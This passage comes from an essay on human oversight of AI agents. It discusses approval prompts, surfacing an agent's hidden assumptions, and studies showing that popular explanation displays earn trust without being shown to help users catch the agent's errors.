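Time is also the wrong measure for some actions. A user will probably want to be asked before even an accurate agent deletes a folder or emails a client, which is why Magentic-UI has compulsory approvals. But an approval request helps only if it includes the facts that might be wrong. A user asked "Pay $120 for four museum tickets?" might say yes without knowing that the agent picked the wrong day. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also wanted to be able to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only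 accepting or rejecting its suggestion. Woods made the same complaint about expert systems in 1985.

Many of an agent's decisions are too small to justify interrupting the user but still change the answer. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Listing such assumptions at the end is a sensible compromise, because the user can correct them before acting on the answer. If the user and the agent agreed on a plan beforehand, the list can cover only what the plan left open.

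### Popular displays

Filtered Decision Logs have the strongest approval figure of these designs. Of 50 people who tried the display, 46 gave a thumbs-up when asked whether the ranked evidence had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation. The 46 included all 25 professionals, who worked in software or AI.

These ratings are very weak evidence of whether the display helps people catch errors, because nobody had to decide whether a recommendation was wrong. Participants answered one question, once, after guided sessions in which everyone saw the ranking. The question combined understanding with trust, so a thumbs-up could mean either. The persuasive display in the worked example at the start might have received just as many.

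When researchers measured both approval and accuracy, the two sometimes went together. Of the three summaries Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared, the specification was the favourite and also exposed the most errors. Although 17 of the 20 participants in Wu and colleagues' study found the graph helpful for reviewing, participants misjudged 8 of the 23 runs they reviewed with it.

In *Sensemaking in Multi-Agent LLM Interfaces*, Pareek, Govers and colleagues (2026) had people use five versions of an interface to a multi-agent system to find information and solve logic problems. The amount of visible process that people found "just right" varied with the task, the interface, their expertise and how inclined they already were to trust AI. A display could therefore win approval from people inclined to trust AI by showing them little that they would need to question.

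In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), builders of multi-agent systems wanted detailed internal information for developers and simpler views for users, partly to build trust. One expected users to demand "prove it!" Builders may be tempted to settle for a tidy diagram of agents passing messages to each other, which might satisfy that demand without proving anything.

The career adviser would be easy to test properly. Researchers could give it an outdated report on the job market in half its runs, show the ranking to half the participants, and count how many of the good and bad recommendations each group accepts.
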